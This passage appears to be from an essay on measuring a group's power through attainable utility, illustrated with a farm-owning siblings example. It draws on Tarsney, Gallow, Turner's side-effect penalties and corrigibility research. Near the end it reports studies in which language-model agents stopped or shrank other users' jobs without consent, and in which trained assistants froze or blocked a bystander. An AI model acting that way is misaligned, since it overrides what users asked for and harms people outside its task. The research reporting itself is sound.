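The proof concerns agents that maximise expected utility, with randomly drawn utility functions. Tarsney assumes very little about the probability distribution. It must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probabilities. It must not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and it must give zero probability to an agent valuing all outcomes equally. A useful ranking of option sets should then meet a modest condition. If it puts one set at least as high as another, such an agent should be at least as likely to choose the first set under any of these distributions.

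To show that no complete ranking meets this condition, Tarsney compares two option sets. With four possible outcomes, the first set lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets the agent pick one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each.

Tarsney calls agents "easy to please" if they like nearly every outcome. Suppose such an agent gets utility 0 from one outcome and 1 from each of the others. With the first set, it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1. With the second set, it can get at most 5/6, because the bad outcome always has a probability of at least 1/6.

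Other agents are "hard to please". If an agent gets 1 from a single outcome and 0 from the rest, the first set gives it only 1/3, the highest probability that set allows for the agent's favourite outcome. The second set gives it 1/2.

A random agent will almost certainly choose the first set if nearly all agents are easy to please in this way, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow both cases, so ranking either set above the other will be wrong in one of them. Calling the sets equal doesn't help, because that would require the agent to be equally likely to choose either.

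Tarsney also considers a natural numerical measure of power. For each event (any collection of outcomes), we find the highest probability the agent could give it, then average these probabilities over all events. In the four-outcome example, the two sets get the same score because the first set's advantage in making large collections of outcomes likely cancels out the second's advantage in making single outcomes likely.

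The sets are easier to compare when a coalition's goals are fixed, because we know which goals to use. The first set is better for every member if all are easy to please and each has a different outcome to avoid, and the second is better for every member if all are hard to please. But suppose the coalition has two members, one of each kind. With the easy-to-please member's entry first, the vector is (1, 1/3) for the first set and (5/6, 1/2) for the second. Both vectors average 2/3, although the members prefer different sets. Neither set ranks above the other, because the members disagree, and learning more about their goals wouldn't change that.

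Some comparisons hold whatever the goals are. Tarsney notes that an agent with absolute power, one that can bring about any outcome with certainty, has the highest possible expected utility for any goal. The incompleteness therefore matters less for agents with a good chance of getting close to absolute power, and more for agents whose choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

### Penalising changes in either direction

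Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation*, the method that gave attainable utility its name, also deals with an unknown goal. It penalises a robot for changing how well the robot could achieve each goal on a list of stand-ins.

To find the penalty for an action, we calculate the attainable utility for each goal on the list if the robot takes the action and if it does nothing. We then add up the differences, ignoring their signs:

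Penalty = |AU₁(act) − AU₁(do nothing)| + … + |AUₙ(act) − AUₙ(do nothing)|.

We divide this by the sum of the attainable utilities if the robot does nothing, so that changing the units of all the goals together doesn't change the result. Then we multiply by λ and subtract the product from the robot's ordinary reward. A higher λ makes the robot more cautious. By default, the experiments used a λ of 0.67 and 30 stand-in goals.

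We can calculate the same sum for the siblings' offers, treating "decline" as doing nothing. The last column counts only the losses.

| Offer | Change from declining | Sum of all changes | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+2, +1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (+8, +1, −3) | 12 | 3 |
| C | (+5, +5, −2) | 12 | 2 |
| D | (+26, +26, −4) | 56 | 4 |

Offer A gets a penalty although nobody loses anything. A storm that turned (4, 4, 4) into (2, 3, 4) would get the same penalty, because the entries would change by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Penalizing gains and losses equally suits a robot that might resist shutdown, but we can't use the penalty to tell whether a coalition has become more powerful.

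An earlier method, relative reachability, penalises only decreases, though it measures how easily a robot can reach various states instead of how well it can achieve various goals. Counting only decreases comes closer to what a coalition needs, because the sum of losses is zero exactly when no coordinate falls, which is also when an acquisition passes the Pareto test. But if we use the sum to compare acquisitions that do cause losses, we are again adding different members' utilities, which requires a common unit.

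The experiments also suggest that attainable utilities for different goals often change together. Turner and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds, including one where a robot had to reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved. Five random stand-in goals were enough to get careful behaviour, even though none was designed to describe the damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complex setting based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. This is probably because damage such as a broken machine gets in the way of many different goals.

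If this is also true of coalitions, the Pareto ordering will rank more pairs than it would if the coordinates were independent. But accidents in a grid world aren't much like the siblings' offers, because a broken machine is bad for nearly everyone who might want to use it, while the condition attached to offer B restricts woodland in particular.

Later work still penalises changes in both directions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) averages the sizes of the changes over a list of scores between 0 and 1, one of which can record whether people can still reach the off-switch. The agent it describes prioritises limiting these changes over doing its task.

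### A committee with vetoes

The Pareto ordering can also describe how a group decides. Suppose each member of a committee can veto any change, and vetoes exactly those that would lower their own utility. The committee then accepts a change only if no coordinate falls.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a committee ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds what else is on the pizza. If each gets a utility of 1 when their topping is there, plain cheese gives (0, 0), pepperoni gives (1, 0), mushroom gives (0, 1) and a pizza with both gives (1, 1). The committee will swap cheese for any of the others, and will swap either single topping for both. But it won't swap one single topping for the other, so its choice between them depends on which it started with.

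Wentworth also argues the converse, that if a system has a finite number of options and its preferences never form a cycle, we can describe those preferences as the decisions of a committee with vetoes. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. This is one reason some theorists describe a single mind as a group of parts that each want something different.

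If each sibling vetoed any offer that lowered their own attainable utility, only offer A would pass. Real siblings might vote differently, because each person's attainable utility is calculated as if the whole farm were used for them. Suppose the woodland sibling expects the others to allow only one hectare of trees anyway. Offer B permits one hectare, so this sibling has no reason to veto it, even though their entry falls from 4 to 1.

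Wentworth later concluded that a committee like this can do better by making a contract. *Why Not Subagents?* explains how, with another pizza example. David gets a utility of 1 from mushroom, 2 from pepperoni and 3 from anchovy, while John gets 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni.

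Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With vetoes they keep what they have, so David gets 2 on average and John gets 1.5. If both promise in advance not to use these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

These promises don't always help both of them. If the offer of pepperoni comes three-quarters of the time and the offer of anchovy only a quarter, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by making David's promise apply at random, one time in three. They then swap mushroom for anchovy a quarter of the time and anchovy for pepperoni another quarter. They end up with anchovy as often as they would without a contract, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David now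 gets 2.75 on average, and John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that this works in general. If a committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either and a third, its members can gain by agreeing to fill in the missing preferences. They will keep making such contracts until the committee acts as though it had a single utility function. So a veto committee may be impossible to exploit and still miss gains that all its members would like.

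This argument assumes that the members can make binding promises and expect the same offers. If David and John disagree about how often each offer will come, there may be no probabilities that look good to both, although they might agree on a bet instead. The members also have to think ahead when they sign the contract, which they don't do when they trade in the simple version of the model. Many contracts may benefit everyone, so the members still have to bargain over which one to sign.

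The siblings' situation is harder because they can accept only one offer. If they expected many offers over the years, some good for orchards and others for woodland, the woodland sibling might agree not to veto offer C in exchange for a similar promise from the others. But here no later offer can make up for the loss. The others could pay the woodland sibling directly, but offer C would still reduce the maximum woodland the farm could have from four hectares to two.

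## When does acquisition raise every member's attainable utility?

Offer A lowers nobody's entry because the siblings can accept it and still do everything they could have done without it. If they leave the new land empty, they have their four hectares as before. Any acquisition that keeps every old policy available passes the Pareto test, whatever the members want, because adding policies to a set can't lower the best result in it.

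This assumes that four hectares of trees next to an empty field is the same outcome as four hectares of trees alone. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers "grand world" decisions, where each outcome is described in enough detail to show what the agent chose. Accepting and declining then never lead to the same outcome, so neither option set can contain the other. With fixed goals, we can avoid this by treating two outcomes as the same if they have equal utility for every member. None of the siblings cares about empty fields, so offer A keeps every old option that matters to them.

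### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney states the condition for agents whose goals we don't know. One option set gives at least as much power as another by *inclusion* if it contains every lottery in the other. An agent that maximises expected utility then does at least as well with the first set as with the second, whatever its goal. If the first set also contains a lottery that the second lacks, agents with some possible goals do strictly better, though others may gain nothing.

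A stronger condition, *interiority*, guarantees a strict gain for every goal except complete indifference. It requires the new set to contain each old lottery and every lottery that a small enough change to its probabilities would produce.

Suppose the siblings are bad at farming. Whatever they do, the farm will end up as all orchard, all pasture or all woodland. They get the use they aim for with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.25. If someone gives them a tractor, the first probability rises to 0.8 and the other two fall to 0.1 each. For a sibling who gets a utility of 1 from one use and 0 from the others, attainable utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

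The tractor also helps with other goals. Without it, the siblings' best policy for any goal is worth 0.25 times the utility of the best outcome for that goal plus 0.75 times the average utility of the three outcomes. With the tractor, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Shifting weight from the average to the best outcome raises the total unless all three outcomes are equally good.

Tarsney's proof uses a smaller shift. We start from the best old lottery for some goal and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, such as by changing (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.51, 0.25, 0.24). Interiority ensures that the new set contains the improved lottery if the shift is small enough, so the best new lottery for that goal is strictly better than the best old one.

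Interiority rarely holds for something like buying land. If the siblings can already rule out an outcome, they can't make it any less likely. Suppose a purchase makes a five-hectare orchard possible for the first time. Someone whose only wish is that the farm never has a five-hectare orchard was already fully satisfied and gains nothing. Interiority has to cover this goal too, even if nobody in the coalition has it.

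### Why serving every goal requires inclusion

Foster's ordering reduces to set inclusion when the list of preferences contains every possible ranking of the options. This also holds for lotteries and utility functions, provided the coalition can choose at random between its policies.

Inclusion can depend on whether the siblings can choose at random. Suppose that if they decline an offer, a coin flip will decide between an orchard and a wood, and if they accept, they can choose between the two. Their two certain outcomes don't include the coin flip, but attainable utility doesn't fall for any goal, because the flip is worth the average of the two outcomes and the better one is worth at least that much. If the siblings can also flip a coin of their own, they can recreate the original coin flip, so inclusion holds.

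For three outcomes, we can draw the lotteries as points in a triangle. Each corner represents one outcome with certainty, and points closer to a corner give that outcome a higher probability. If the coalition can reach two points, it can also reach every point on the line between them by choosing randomly between the two. Its option set is therefore *convex*, meaning it has no holes or dents.

For a given goal, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on parallel straight lines in the triangle. The goal's attainable utility is the highest expected utility among the lines that touch the option set.

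Now suppose the new set lacks some old lottery. Because the new set is convex, we can draw a straight line with that lottery on one side and the whole new set on the other. We choose a goal whose lines of equal utility are parallel to this one, with utility rising towards the old lottery. The old lottery is better for this goal than anything in the new set, so the goal's attainable utility has fallen. The same argument works with more than three outcomes, using a flat surface instead of a line.

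So if an acquisition takes away even one lottery that the coalition can't recreate, attainable utility falls for some possible goal, though it may be a goal that no member has.

### One option per member

For a fixed coalition, we need to check only one option per member. An acquisition meets Foster's condition, applied to the members' goals, if it leaves each member an option at least as good for them as their best option if the coalition declines. If that option is strictly better for every member, every member's attainable utility rises. A coalition of ten therefore needs at most ten such options, even if it loses thousands of others.

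Suppose a neighbour offers to swap the siblings' farm for five hectares across the valley. The new land is good for fruit, grass or trees, but its deeds require the whole plot to have a single use. If the siblings accept, their vector rises from (4, 4, 4) to (5, 5, 5), because they could use all five hectares for any one sibling's preferred purpose.

Inclusion fails here because the siblings can no longer have two hectares of orchard and two of woodland. By the geometric argument, some goal must therefore lose attainable utility. One example is the goal of a cousin who wants to see fruit trees and forest trees growing on the same farm. The cousin isn't a member, so the vector has no entry for this loss.

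The test is easier to pass than inclusion, but unlike inclusion, it requires us to know what each member wants. If we are wrong about one sibling's goal, we could check the wrong option.

### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow objects that some claims about the usefulness of power are true by definition. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is useful. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if you give up nothing to get them, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to spend their time collecting candles.

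Tarsney replies that the results on inclusion and interiority, though elementary, are informative because they cover several more specific things that people have thought useful for most goals, including survival, information and money. They also imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to get a larger option set.

Attainable utility is more vulnerable to Gallow's objection than inclusion, because it is defined in terms of the members' own ends. It is trivially true that a coalition with higher entries can serve its members' goals better, but we can't tell from the definition whether a particular field, grant or soil survey will raise those entries. The reply to Gallow therefore depends on how well real acquisitions fit the conditions.

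### Money

A gift of money seems to satisfy inclusion, because the siblings can leave it in the bank. If the money would buy one more hectare suitable for any use, their vector rises to (5, 5, 5). Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and energy might even satisfy interiority, but acknowledges that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

Part of the idealisation is that money can buy something for every goal. If nobody nearby is selling land where forest trees will grow, the gift raises the vector only to (5, 5, 4), so no entry falls but the woodland sibling gains nothing.

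Another part is that unspent money makes no difference. Suppose the county gives free saplings to poor farmers, and the siblings can't get enough saplings for four hectares any other way. If the gift of money disqualifies them, they lose the saplings even if they leave the money in the bank, and the woodland entry falls.

Gallow gives more general reasons why more options can be bad. Choosing from a larger menu takes longer, so someone might reasonably prefer a short, curated list. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment and competition. Similarly, Foster explicitly assumes that extra options offer a greater opportunity only if the added burden of deciding doesn't outweigh their benefits. Attainable utility can account for these drawbacks if we include them in the results of each policy, but then the larger menu no longer contains the old options with their old results.

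### Survival

An agent that no longer exists can't choose anything, so its option set contains a single lottery. Tarsney points out that if the agent had survived, it could perhaps have produced the same lottery by doing nothing, in which case survival would satisfy inclusion.

For a coalition, survival could mean that its members keep acting together. Suppose that if the siblings dissolve their partnership, the farm passes to a conservation trust, which will let it grow wild. If they stay together, they can let it grow wild themselves, and they also have other options.

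This works only if the siblings can do everything the trust can do. The trust might be able to protect the land by law for centuries, while the siblings can't bind their heirs. If the woodland sibling's goal were to keep the trees standing for as long as possible, dissolving the partnership could give that sibling a higher entry than keeping it. A surviving agent may also be unable to reproduce the effect of its absence by doing nothing, because other people react to its presence.

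### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the siblings don't know whether their soil is clay or chalk and consider the two equally likely. If they plant apples, the orchard sibling will get four hectares of healthy trees on clay but none on chalk. Cherries will give that sibling one hectare on clay and three on chalk. Either choice gives an average of two hectares. If the siblings can find out which soil they have with a free test, they can plant apples on clay and cherries on chalk, for an average of (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 hectares.

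In general, let f(*j*, *k*) be the probability of test result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Without the test, the siblings have to choose one act for all results, so they get the largest total:

maxⱼ [f(*j*, 1) + … + f(*j*, *t*)].

With the test, they can choose a different act for each result and get

maxⱼ f(*j*, 1) + … + maxⱼ f(*j*, *t*).

The second expression is at least as large as the first, because choosing the same act after every result is still an option. The two are equal only if a single act is best after every result. In the example, the products are 2 and 0 for apples and 0.5 and 1.5 for cherries. Each fruit's products total 2, so the first expression is 2. The second adds the larger product for each result, 2 and 1.5, which gives 3.5.

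The whole gain from the test comes from matching the trees to the soil, since the test doesn't make good soil more likely. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule that a person's expected belief after seeing evidence equals their belief beforehand. If oaks grow equally well on clay and chalk, the woodland sibling neither gains nor loses from the test.

Tarsney presents this as another case of inclusion. If the siblings ignore the information, they can still have any lottery they could have had without it. A theorem by David Blackwell extends the idea to comparisons between tests. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when every strategy achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. Equivalently,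 the second test's results are a noisy version of the first's. A test of soil type and a test for sheep parasites would normally be unranked, since neither reproduces the other's results.

Good's proof assumes that the observation is free and doesn't affect how well any act will turn out, but both assumptions can fail. If a seller sees the siblings surveying a field and raises the price, they can't get the old price back by ignoring the survey. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions.

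One of Gallow's examples, "Pay for Ignorance", shows how a prediction can make free information harmful. An agent that wants only paperclips will later have a chance to hand over one paperclip. A perfectly accurate predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and none otherwise. Before choosing, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction.

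In Gallow's version, the agent chooses whatever it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over a paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100 paperclips. If it does know, it refuses, because handing one over would only leave it with one fewer. The predictor predicts this refusal and gives it nothing. So an agent that anticipates its own later choice gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more, and ends up with 9 instead of 0.

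An agent that could stick to a plan would not pay the 90. It would hear the prediction and still hand over the single paperclip, ending up with 99. The information therefore harms only an agent that can't commit to ignoring it. A coalition might have the same weakness if its members can't trust one another to keep to a plan after reading a survey.

### Paying for an acquisition

Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most of them close off some possibilities. Even offer A would fail if the neighbour asked for half a hectare of the siblings' land in return. The vector would then be (5.5, 4.5, 3.5). The woodland sibling gained nothing from the original offer, so any loss of usable land would leave that sibling worse off. If the new land included a hectare where forest trees would grow, the woodland sibling's entry would be 4.5, and all three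 would gain.

Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help with many of our goals, but most of us wouldn't give up the time it takes to make the money, especially with a high chance of failure. For a coalition, the option set after accepting already reflects what the members give up, and it has to reflect the risk of failure too.

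Risk breaks inclusion even when the probability of loss is tiny. Suppose the siblings can sue a neighbour over a disputed field. If they win, their vector will be (12, 8, 5). If they lose, legal fees will take the whole farm and leave them with (0, 0, 0). Once they sue, they can no longer guarantee any particular use of the land, so a person who wanted only to be certain of having one hectare of trees would do worse.

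Each sibling's entry is an expected number of hectares, though, so a large enough gain can make up for the risk. If the probability of losing is 0.1, their vector is (10.8, 7.2, 4.5), and every entry is higher than 4. More generally, a member with an entry of *d* after declining and *w* after winning gains from the lawsuit if the probability of losing is below

1 − *d*/*w*,

assuming that a loss leaves them with 0. The limits are 2/3 for the orchard sibling, 1/2 for the pasture sibling and 1/5 for the woodland sibling. All the entries rise only if the probability is below 1/5, the lowest of the three.

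This makes Tarsney's point about risk more specific. If a prize satisfies interiority, an agent with any goal except indifference will accept a small enough risk to get it. If it satisfies only inclusion, some agents won't accept any risk, because the prize gives them nothing they want. For a coalition to accept the risk without lowering an entry, every member must gain something from winning.

Giving up options need not lower any member's attainable utility if the coalition is certain it can get them back. Turner proves that if an agent can return to a state with certainty and delay doesn't reduce its reward, it can attain a long-run average reward at least as high as if it had started there, whatever its reward function. Suppose offer D allowed the siblings to return the new land and plant trees again. If they didn't mind the wait, their vector would be (30, 30, 4), and no entry would fall.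 But if there were only a 90% chance that a court would uphold their right to return the land, the woodland entry would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Turner notes that the result can fail when the probability of return is less than 1.

### Larger coalitions

An acquisition that satisfies inclusion lowers no member's entry, whatever the size of the coalition. Without inclusion, each new member is another person whose entry might fall.

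Suppose each member has a 0.9 probability of gaining, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* members gain is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.73 for three members, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty. For ten members to have a 0.9 probability of all gaining, each would need a probability of about 0.99.

Independence is a strong assumption because the same acquisition affects everyone. If all the members want money for different projects, a profitable deal may help all of them and an unprofitable one may help none. In the extreme case where they always gain or lose together, the probability that all gain stays at 0.9 for any number of members.

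Competition between members can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten members each want a different use for some land, and a seller offers them more land if they give up one of the ten uses, chosen at random. The other nine members gain, so each member has a 0.9 probability of gaining, but all ten cannot gain together. Offers B, C and D are similar, except that the siblings know in advance which use will suffer.

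## When does acquisition raise the average but lower someone's coordinate?

Offers B, C and D raise the siblings' average because the orchard and pasture siblings gain more hectares than the woodland sibling loses. In each case, a condition attached to the land causes the loss. An acquisition can have the same effect without any such condition if the coalition has to wait for its new resources or risk its existing ones. A member who has no use for the new resources then shares the delay or risk but gains nothing.

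### Waiting for growth

Suppose a merchant and a host own a vineyard together. The merchant wants to sell as much wine as possible. The host wants to supply the village festival every year, and the vineyard already produces all the wine the festival can use. We choose units so that each partner's attainable utility is 1 if they leave the vineyard as it is, giving the vector (1, 1).

The partners could dig up the old vines and plant a larger vineyard. The new vines would produce nothing for four years and then 2.2 times the old harvest. Both partners have a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so delaying a stream of results by four years multiplies its value by 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The merchant's attainable utility becomes 0.656 × 2.2, or about 1.44. The host can't use the extra wine, so the host's attainable utility becomes 0.656.

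The new vector is about (1.44, 0.66), and its average is 1.05. Judged by the average, the partners are 5% more powerful, although the host has lost a third of what they could attain. (The geometric average falls, to about 0.97.)

To get a general rule, let *d* be the factor by which the delay shrinks everything and *g* the factor by which the merchant's harvest grows. The vector becomes (*dg*, *d*), so the average rises when

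*d*(*g* + 1)/2 > 1.

With *d* at 0.656, the average rises only if *g* is more than about 2.05. The merchant gains if *dg* is more than 1, which happens once *g* is above about 1.52. If the new vineyard produced 1.8 times the old harvest, the merchant would therefore want to plant it even though the average would fall to 0.92. The host loses at any value of *g*.

The rule also limits how long the partners can wait. With a growth factor of 2.2, the average rises after a delay of four years but falls to about 0.94 after five. More patient partners lose less by waiting. If the discount factor were 0.99, the vector after four years would be (2.11, 0.96), so the average would rise by more than half and the host would lose only 4%.

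In a larger coalition, one host has much less effect on the average. If nine merchants and one host owned the vineyard, the average would rise for any *g* above 1.58, which is close to the 1.52 that the merchants need. With one merchant and nine hosts, *g* would have to exceed 6.2.

The host loses only because planting the new vineyard destroys the old one. If the old vines could keep producing until the new ones were ready, the host's entry would stay at 1 and the merchant's would rise to about 1.79, so the acquisition would pass the Pareto test. Even a member who can use the growth may lose if they are less patient than the others. If the host could use all the extra wine but had a discount factor of 0.8, their entry would be 0.8⁴ × 2.2, or about 0.90.

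The average can rise even when most members lose. In the detour that Turner and colleagues describe, the action that leads to more POWER is the worse choice for two-thirds of goals. A similar case with fixed goals has three friends who each want to visit a different town. A direct road goes to two of the towns, while a longer road goes to all three but takes one more day. If reaching a town is worth 1 by the direct road and 0.9 by the longer one, the vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The longer road raises the average from 0.67 to 0.9, but two of the three friends do slightly worse.

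### Risking ruin and closing options

A risk of ruin shrinks the entries in the same way as a delay. Suppose the new vines cause no delay but fail with probability *p*, leaving the partners with nothing. The average then rises when

(1 − *p*)(*g* + 1)/2 > 1.

When *g* is 2.2, this holds for any *p* below 0.375. If *p* is 0.3, the vector is (1.54, 0.7) and the average is 1.12. The host gains nothing if the vines succeed, so any risk lowers the host's entry.

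The siblings' lawsuit can have the same result even though all three would gain from winning. All three entries rise only if the probability of losing is below 0.2, but the average rises whenever it is below 0.52. At 0.4, the vector is (7.2, 4.8, 3), so the average rises from 4 to 5 while the woodland entry falls from 4 to 3.

Even a chance of absolute power can lower a member's coordinate. Tarsney notes that agents might accept large risks to get absolute power, but have less reason to if their prospects are already very good. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, absolute power is worth 1 to everyone, and seeking it carries a 30% risk that every member ends up with 0. If a coalition's vector is (0.9, 0.2) when it declines the gamble, accepting changes it to (0.7, 0.7). The average rises from 0.55 to 0.7, but the first member's coordinate falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

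An acquisition can also close off a member's best option while opening more options overall. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, X, Y and Z. One path leads to X with probability 1/2, Y with 1/3 and Z with 1/6. On the other path, the agent can choose either X with probability 1/3 and Y with 1/2, or X with 1/6 and Y with 2/3, and Z has probability 1/6 either way.

As with the orchard and woodland parcels, the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, not the smaller set itself. Here the relabelling swaps X and Y. An agent with random goals is equally likely to take either path, because its decision depends only on whether it prefers X or Y.

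In a coalition where one member wants only X and the other wants only Y, the path without a choice gives (1/2, 1/3) and the path with a choice gives (1/3, 2/3). The additional option raises the average from 5/12 to 1/2 but lowers the coordinate of the member who wants X from 1/2 to 1/3.

Finally, an acquisition can itself conflict with a member's goal, for example if one sibling wants the family never to own more land than their grandparents did.

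### The average depends on the units

Offer B raised the average, but lowered it when we counted woodland in tenths of a hectare. It also lowers the average if we divide the orchard sibling's utilities by ten. The vector then changes from (0.4, 4, 4) to (1.2, 5, 1), and the average falls from 2.8 to 2.4.

Neither change affects the farm or the siblings' preferences. Dividing all of a person's utilities by ten doesn't change which policy has the highest expected utility, so the orchard sibling would make the same choices. We can't tell from those choices which of the two scales to use.

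If we multiply the orchard sibling's utilities by *c*, offer B changes the sum of the entries by 8*c* + 1 − 3, so the average rises only if *c* is more than 1/4. We can therefore say that offer B makes the siblings more powerful on average only if we assume that a hectare of orchard counts for more than a quarter as much as a hectare of pasture or woodland. The vineyard result also depends on how we scale utilities. If the host's utilities count double, the average falls from 1.5 to 1.38 instead of rising.

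Hectares are convenient because we can measure them, but they don't reflect how much each sibling cares. We could instead score each sibling's outcomes from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. If the siblings have all four offers, the best outcomes are 30 hectares of orchard, 30 of pasture and 4 of woodland. On this scale, offer B lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.27. But if the neighbour who made offer D withdraws it, the largest possible orchard is 12 hectares and the largest pasture is 9. Offer B then raises the average slightly, from 0.593 to 0.602. It seems strange that an offer the siblings don't take could determine whether another one makes them more powerful.

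We could instead divide each member's utilities by what they could attain if the coalition declined. The average would then measure proportional growth, as it does for the vineyard, where both partners start at 1. But this gives a lot of weight to members who start with very little. If a member's attainable utility rises from 0.01 to 0.05, their growth factor of 5 could outweigh heavy losses for several others.

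Heitzig and Potham avoid arbitrary scales by defining a goal as a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. They measure the person's ability to attain it as a discounted probability, which lies between 0 and 1. They point out that this natural range also prevents a "utility monster", someone with unbounded utility, from outweighing everyone else.

This works well for goals that people either attain or don't, but the siblings can attain theirs to different degrees, so we would have to choose thresholds. If each sibling's goal is to have at least four hectares, the siblings already score (1, 1, 1), and offer B lowers the average to 2/3. If the goal is at least ten hectares, they start at (0, 0, 0), and offer B raises the average to 1/3. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of units did.

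Heitzig and Potham's bits give people a common unit, and their rules require that swapping two people's levels of power make no difference. But the bits depend on how many possible goals a person could attain, so a member with one fixed goal who is sure to attain it would have log₂ 1, or zero, bits. Their rule of treating people alike could still justify giving members equal weights, but only once we have a unit for comparing them.

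Perhaps the best justification for any set of weights is that the members agreed to it before they knew which offers they would get. If the siblings decided in advance that a hectare counts the same for each of them, none of them could choose the weights to suit offer B. They would still be trading one person's losses against another's gains, but at least they would have chosen how to do so themselves.

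### AI agents with a shared budget

Some recent experiments with AI agents score a group by a weighted total and also record what happens to individual members. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies language-model agents that each work for a different user but share a resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight. The computing budget is too small for all the jobs, and any agent can stop or shrink another agent's jobs. The experimenters gave each job a priority and scored the team by the total value of the work it completed.

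Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and those based on Claude Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so higher totals coincided with some users losing work they had asked for.

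This doesn't prove that the interference raised the totals. Paliskara and colleagues also found that many agents in large teams never act, and that teams with less participation score lower. An active team is more likely both to finish valuable jobs and to interfere with someone's job, so activity could explain some of the pattern.

In another of their settings, the sacrifice is more deliberate. Four users each want a software fix included in a release, but there isn't enough time to test them all. Teams of Claude agents left to themselves delivered about 80% of the value of the best feasible plan. The experimenters then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader, whose first message dropped the lowest-priority fix. With these changes, teams delivered 97%. Someone's fix had to be left out in both cases, but in the second case the release manager's priorities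 determined whose.

These totals measure what the users got. A user's attainable utility is what they could have got if the agents had used the whole budget on that user's jobs, so stopping a job halfway through the night doesn't change it. The experiments are therefore evidence about how a group divides its resources, and only indirectly about what it could do for each member.

### An assistant that serves one person

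In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant helps someone else. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, score a point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its training doesn't factor in the bystander's interests.

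The study measures *empowerment*, an agent's influence on the world. This is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the state of the world a few steps later, or how much we learn about the later state by finding out what the agent did. In simple deterministic worlds, measuring it amounts to counting reachable states. An agent has two bits of empowerment if each of its four equally likely moves reliably takes it to a different cell, and zero if it ends up in the same cell whatever it does.

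Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each, training some to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
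|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, and those trained to help with an inferred goal did so in 49% to 96%. The training goal made no significant difference for the two weaker kinds of assistant, but a large difference for the two stronger kinds.

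The 96% figure comes from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. An assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because the user's empowerment was already calculated as if the bystander would move at random.

Other bystanders lost out in less direct ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there. The bystander did worse than with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

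Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander must lose overall if the assistant makes harmful trades often enough. Suppose each trade that helps the user takes at least half a bit from the bystander, and the trained assistant makes four more of these trades than a random one would. The bystander then loses at least two bits. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up with less. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layout can harm the bystander with one assistant and not with another.

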